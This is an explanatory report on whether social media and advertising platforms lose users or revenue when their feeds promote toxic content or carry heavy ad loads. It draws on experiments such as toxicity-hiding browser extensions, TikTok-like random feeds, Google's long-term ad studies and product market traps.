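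Software scored each text from 0 to 1 by estimating the share of readers who would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The extension hid everything above 0.3, which was about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen. (ProMarket's summary, by one of the researchers, gives the cut-off as 0.2.)

Over six weeks, time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. Participants saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At 2022 ad prices, the researchers estimate that the two companies lost about $440 in total, or roughly 60 cents per participant. In the paper's latest revision, from May 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report falls in time spent, content viewed and ads seen.

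People who had toxic posts hidden from them spent some of the freed time on competitors' sites. Their time on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, or 22%. Their own posts also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. A platform that removed toxic posts would therefore lose some of its users' time, while part of the benefit might go to other sites where those users also write.

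These results contradict the idea that hostile content drives users away. If they hold for a whole platform, Facebook would lose money by hiding hostile posts unless advertisers paid more for the remaining ad space.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The control group kept all its posts, so usage may have fallen partly because the other group had less to read. The researchers reply that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that an earlier experiment reduced like-minded posts on Facebook without reducing time spent there. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. This supports the claim that toxicity attracts attention, but it does not show how much of the 9% fall in usage toxicity explains.

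The extension also worked only on computers, where participants said they spent 56% of their Facebook time. If their phone use did not change, their total time on Facebook fell by about 5%.

### Whether users were better off

In the survey experiment, the researchers also asked how much money participants would want for reading similar posts again. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but no significant difference between a post with swearing and a neutral one. What people click on can therefore differ from what they prefer, but not all toxic posts make readers worse off.

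In a later experiment, reported in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and followed 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

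In this study, unlike the earlier one, the extension hid an equal share of random, non-toxic posts for some participants, and their mental health did not change. The researchers think that hiding toxic posts made people lonelier, because such posts often come from friends or from the user's own political side. The effect was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussion centers on topics more than personal ties.

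The estimate comes from 664 participants and needs confirming in a larger sample. But it means some of the time Facebook lost in the first experiment may have been time people valued. The estimate does not cover harm to the targets of abuse or to people who never use the platform.

### Replacing the ranking with random posts

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a platform and used a far larger sample. The platform, an Indian app similar to TikTok that Kalra calls TipTop, has about 200 million users and ranks posts to maximise the time people spend on it. TipTop replaced the ranked feed with randomly picked posts for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept the ranking for another 6 million.

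Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts (in this study, posts attacking or threatening India's Muslim minority). They also spent 35% less time on the app. For each rupee of advertising revenue that TipTop lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts. Users normally saw about 19 a month, so the 27% reduction cost TipTop roughly 2 rupees (about two US cents) per user.

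The 35% figure reflects more than the removal of hate, because a random feed also takes away the romantic or religious posts that someone enjoys. People would probably have left even if TipTop had carried nothing toxic. By Kalra's figures, the number of posts people viewed fell by 14%, from 247 to 212, so about half of the fall in toxic views came from people viewing less of everything.

The average also combines opposite effects on different users. People who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 49% fewer, while those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 a month instead of 10. The first group reduced its viewing the most, by 23%, and reported spending more time on other platforms. They apparently wanted the posts the ranking had been showing them. People with random feeds were also 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one.

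The ranking matched a taste these users already had, so competition would push TipTop to keep that ranking. Kalra's simulations suggest that a feed that mixes random and personalised posts would spread less toxic content while losing fewer users, but TipTop has not tested this.

### Promoting better posts

Besides deleting posts or showing them at random, a company can promote, demote, add or replace them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Two of the rankings promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third inserted news from 95 credible outlets. The other two replaced political posts with ones that might appeal to both Republicans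 and Democrats, or that contradicted stereotypes of them.

Averaged over the five rankings, daily time spent fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one for its business.

The rise on X is promising, but the extension changed all three sites at once, so some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook and Reddit. Total time on the three sites fell by about a quarter of a minute a day. The ranking that favored posts with appeal to both parties reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two sites, so a less hostile feed does not necessarily raise usage on X.

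Participants became slightly less polarised. The gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially if they got extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. So a feed can be better for a country's politics but a little less pleasant to use, which gives a company no commercial reason to adopt it.

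An experiment on the social network Bluesky found less of a conflict. William Brady and colleagues gave 2,000 people one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one demoted toxic posts and people who posted extremely often. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it.

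After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The result suggests that a company would not necessarily annoy its users by demoting the most extreme users, although Bluesky's users lean left and enjoyment is not the same as time spent or revenue.

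### What a long test reveals

Most product tests are shorter than these experiments, and some effects take months to appear. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from companies that run such tests, reports that changes to a social media ranking affect the number of daily users with a half-life of about a month. This is the time an effect takes to reach half its final size. If it grows along a smooth exponential curve, then after *t* months:

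effect so far = final effect × (1 − 0.5ᵗ)

Short tests mislead most when an immediate gain hides a slower loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search engine shows more ads and immediately gets 6% more clicks on them. People find the extra ads less useful, and their willingness to click on any ad eventually falls by 10%, with half of the remaining decline happening each month. A one-month test would show half of the total decline, and a three-month test would show 88% of it.

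| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Total ad clicks against the old level |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 0% | +6.0% |
| Half a month | 2.9% | +2.9% |
| One month | 5.0% | +0.7% |
| Three months | 8.8% | −3.3% |
| One year | 10.0% | −4.6% |

A company that tested the change for two weeks would adopt it and lose money. The gain disappears in little more than a month, whereas in the earlier churn example it lasted sixteen months because each month's loss of users was small.

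Google studied this problem in its search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running a test for longer is not enough, because the immediate effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other changes to the system, and this variation can be larger than the slow effect the company is looking for.

To measure what users learn from seeing more ads, Google runs an experiment in two stages. In the first, one group sees more ads for about three months while another sees the usual number. In the second, both groups see the same ads. If the group that saw more ads still clicks less, the difference must come from what its members learned during those three months.

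The drawback is that nobody sees the result until the experiment ends, so Google also gave the extra ads to a fresh random group each day. On any given day, both groups saw the same kind of ads, but only the long-running group had had time to get used to them. The daily gap between the groups showed that people were learning to ignore ads, which the researchers call ads blindness. Better ads made people more willing to click.

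Google acted on the results by changing its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked, and later by cutting the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this was good for users and the business. They also used the long studies to build a model that predicts slow effects, so engineers could allow for them without waiting three months each time.

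This is strong evidence that a company can find a slow loss and correct its own objective, even though the researchers were describing their employer's success and published no revenue figures. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Users could reduce Google's revenue without leaving, because they could stop clicking on ads, so the harm appeared in the ad clicks that Google was selling.

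### Long tests of feeds and notifications

Platforms have found similar delays in their feeds. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time eventually rose. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that YouTube measured this rise against a holdout group, so the site's general growth does not explain it. Facebook ran the reverse test by giving some random users a feed with fewer of its usual penalties for low quality. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to show ads had the largest effect.

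*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) records the views of people in the industry. They often found that better-quality posts had lower predicted engagement, but generally believed that giving weight to quality made people more likely to keep using a service. Most platforms give quality substantial weight. The participants also named other reasons for this, including pressure from advertisers, regulators and the press, so it does not prove that platforms were trying to retain users.

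Notifications chosen using a poor proxy can waste users' attention without helping the company. An app that sends notifications to the people most likely to click on them will send many to people who would have opened it anyway. Instagram built a model that instead estimates how much difference each notification makes. It then sent far fewer, and Meta (2022) reported no decline in engagement. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a further reduction that raised the share of notifications people clicked on. These corrections cost Meta little because the unnecessary notifications had been earning it little or nothing.

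If users adjusted to the change in the toxicity experiment with a half-life of a month, its six weeks would have shown only about 60% of the final effect. The loss of time on Facebook might later grow, or it might reverse, as YouTube's did between the third week and the third month. A full reversal is less likely because time on Facebook was lower over six months in the trial of alternative rankings, but that trial changed the feed in different ways.

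### How much advertising users tolerate

Google's users reacted strongly to too many ads, but Facebook's users barely react. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82% of the ads that some of their 1,810 American participants would have seen on Facebook. Those participants spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks. The effect stayed small for 19 weeks, with no sign of a delayed response, and little of the extra time came from rival platforms.

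The same paper cites a nine-year experiment on Facebook, which found that 1% more advertising reduces time spent by about 0.09% (an elasticity of 0.094). If this holds for large changes, doubling the number of ads per hour would reduce time spent by about 6%, so Facebook would still show 87% more ads in total. Ad prices would probably fall as the supply grew, but the loss of users' time would do little to restrain the company.

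People were more sensitive to which ads they saw than to how many. When the extension replaced another group's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people, the group's time on the site fell by 13% in the long run. Like Google's results, this suggests that showing irrelevant ads can hurt a company more than showing many ads. But neither change affected how much money people wanted for giving up Facebook for four weeks, so even those who used it less did not seem to value it less.

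Lam (2024), in *Advertising-funded Attention Markets and Antitrust*, found a much larger effect on YouTube. The study covers 3.5 million videos from 10,107 English-language channels, each with more than a million subscribers, and compares videos that just qualify for ads in the middle with those that just miss out. One more ad break reduced a video's views by about 14%, and a sponsor message read aloud by the creator reduced them by about 11%.

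The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Someone who gives up on a video with too many ads can watch another one on YouTube, so the creator loses a view but YouTube may lose nothing. The recommender may also cause part of the fall. YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds, before most mid-video ads would appear, but it may promote a video less if people abandon it at an ad.

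Creators therefore face much stronger pressure to limit ads than YouTube does. The 14% figure is a good estimate of what one creator risks by adding an ad to one video, but not of what YouTube would lose by adding one to every video.

### Users who stay on a worse service

Google's experiments on search ads found that users who saw poor ads ignored ads more often. But in the 2024 ruling that Google had a monopoly in general search, the court cited an internal study which found that the company could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, adds that Google admitted changing its products without worrying that users might go elsewhere. Users can ignore a search ad without having to find a good alternative, as they would if they left the search engine.

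Leaving a social network may be worse than staying because everyone else has stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied this among college students who used TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). The usual way to value a free service is to ask people how much money they would need to give it up alone. The researchers argue that this can be misleading when people suffer from being the only one without the service, so they also measured how much students would value nobody having it.

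In simplified form, the two measures are:

value to one user = benefit of using it with others − benefit of being the only one off it

value to the group = benefit of using it with others − benefit of nobody using it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is $10 a month worse off on Instagram than she would be in a world without it. If only she left, she would miss invitations and jokes and be $30 a month worse off than in that world. The usual measure puts Instagram's value to her at $20 a month, the difference between the two losses. But she would pay up to $10 a month for it to disappear for everyone.

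The experiments, which used real payments, found the same pattern. Both platforms had a positive value by the usual measure, but a negative one after counting the harm to people who stay off them. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist, which they call a product market trap.

The trap is a serious problem for the claim that markets correct bad objectives. A company would see loyal users who demanded money to leave, but its usage and revenue figures would not show that many of them wished the platform did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) limits this finding to the students it studied. Students may be especially afraid of missing out, so the trap could be weaker among people whose friends rely less on one app.

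Limited self-control can also keep people on a service that benefits them little. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that in a 2022 experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, people cut their social media use by 56 minutes a day when they were paid $2.50 for each hour they gave up. This result alone cannot show whether people had been failing to stop or had simply enjoyed the service a little.

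Two experiments by Allcott's group in which people stopped using Facebook, cited in the mental-health study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, provide limited evidence. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and leaving before the 2020 election improved a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06. If people are slightly happier without Facebook and still use it, they may lack self-control, fear missing out or not realise that they would feel better. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, but people keep using Facebook under all three.

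### Advertisers who do not know where their ads appear

Advertisers can discipline a platform only if they know where their ads appear. Ahmad, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Advertisers and Platforms in Monetizing Misinformation*, found that most of the managers they surveyed did not know their companies' ads appeared on misinformation websites. The managers strongly preferred to avoid such sites. When the researchers told them how ad platforms contribute to the problem, those who had been unaware or unsure became more interested in a platform tool to prevent it.

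Automated buying explains much of advertisers' ignorance about where their ads appear. Companies that advertise in a newspaper choose the newspaper, but an online ad platform spreads their ads over millions of sites. Stanford HAI's *Digital advertisers often fund misinformation unwittingly* explains that companies learn a lot about who sees their ads but little about the pages where the ads appear.

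Consumers also buy less from a company when they learn that it advertises on misinformation sites. The study's published version, *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (2024), found that such advertising was pervasive. NewsGuard's *Stanford researchers find that 67% of advertisers unknowingly place ads on misinformation* (2024) puts the fall in demand at 13%. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sites to advertisers, so it has an interest in publicising a large number.

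Even a 13% drop in sales among customers who learn of the ad may cost a company little, because few of its customers ever see it. If 5% of them learned of it, the company would lose about 0.65% of its sales, too little for most managers to notice or explain. This fits the YouTube boycotts, in which advertisers left after newspapers or a blogger publicized where the ads were.

The study concerns websites, where the page's owner receives part of the money, not posts in a social feed. No comparable experiment has varied how toxic a platform is and measured what advertisers then pay. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues instead cite ad prices on Twitter. The average price of showing an ad 1,000 times fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a sign that advertisers' reaction may be small. But X's advertising revenue in 2024 was still more than 60% below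 its 2021 level. Prices can rise even when a platform sells far fewer ads, so their recovery is weak evidence that advertisers came back.

### Comparing the effects

The table lists the estimates alongside the four conditions for self-correction: harm reduces demand, users and advertisers have alternatives, the company detects the loss, and managers act on it.

| Evidence | Change and effect | Bearing on the conditions |
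|---|---|---|
| Kalra | Random feed: time −35%, toxic posts seen −27% | Undermines "harm reduces demand" among users who seek out toxic posts |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, toxicity | Toxic posts hidden: Facebook time −9%, ads seen −27% | Undermines "harm reduces demand", at least for six weeks |
| Stray and colleagues | Alternative rankings: −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, +0.32 on X | Mixed on "harm reduces demand" |
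| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, ads | 82% of ads hidden: Facebook time +6% | Weak support for "harm reduces demand" |
| Lam | One more ad break: a video's views −14% | Supports "alternatives" between videos, not between platforms |
| Hohnhold and colleagues | Phone ads cut by about 50%, with a gain to the business | Supports all but "alternatives", which Google's users did not need |
| YouTube's tabloid policy | Watch time −0.5% after three weeks, higher after three months | Supports "harm reduces demand"; shows that detection needs a long test |
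| Google's search quality study | Worse results, no loss of revenue | Undermines "harm reduces demand" and "alternatives" |
| Bursztyn and colleagues | Positive value to one user, negative value to the group | Undermines "alternatives" |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Most managers unaware of their ads on misinformation sites | Advertising demand falls only if advertisers find out |

Kalra's 35% is the largest effect, but it measures the value of personalisation as a whole. The 9% fall in time spent on Facebook is a better guide to how much usage a platform might lose by removing hostile posts. That is a very large fall for a company that ended its strictest limits on political content when people logged in 0.18% less often. Even if the true loss were a twentieth as big, a team that judged the removal of hostile posts by its effect on usage would reject it.

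The gains from better quality seem to be much smaller. Goodrow's 2021 article reported that YouTube's tabloid policy eventually increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. A company can detect a difference that small only with a very large holdout group, which means keeping many users on a version it believes is worse. Large platforms have enough users to do this, but one with a few hundred thousand users could lose the same share of its audience and never find out why.

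Managers' decisions are the hardest part to test, since nobody can randomly assign companies to patient and impatient managers. Google and YouTube both acted on effects that took time to appear, but YouTube's managers kept their tabloid policy while its measured results were still unfavorable. Experiments can estimate a change's effect on a company after three months, but managers still have to decide whether to wait that long.
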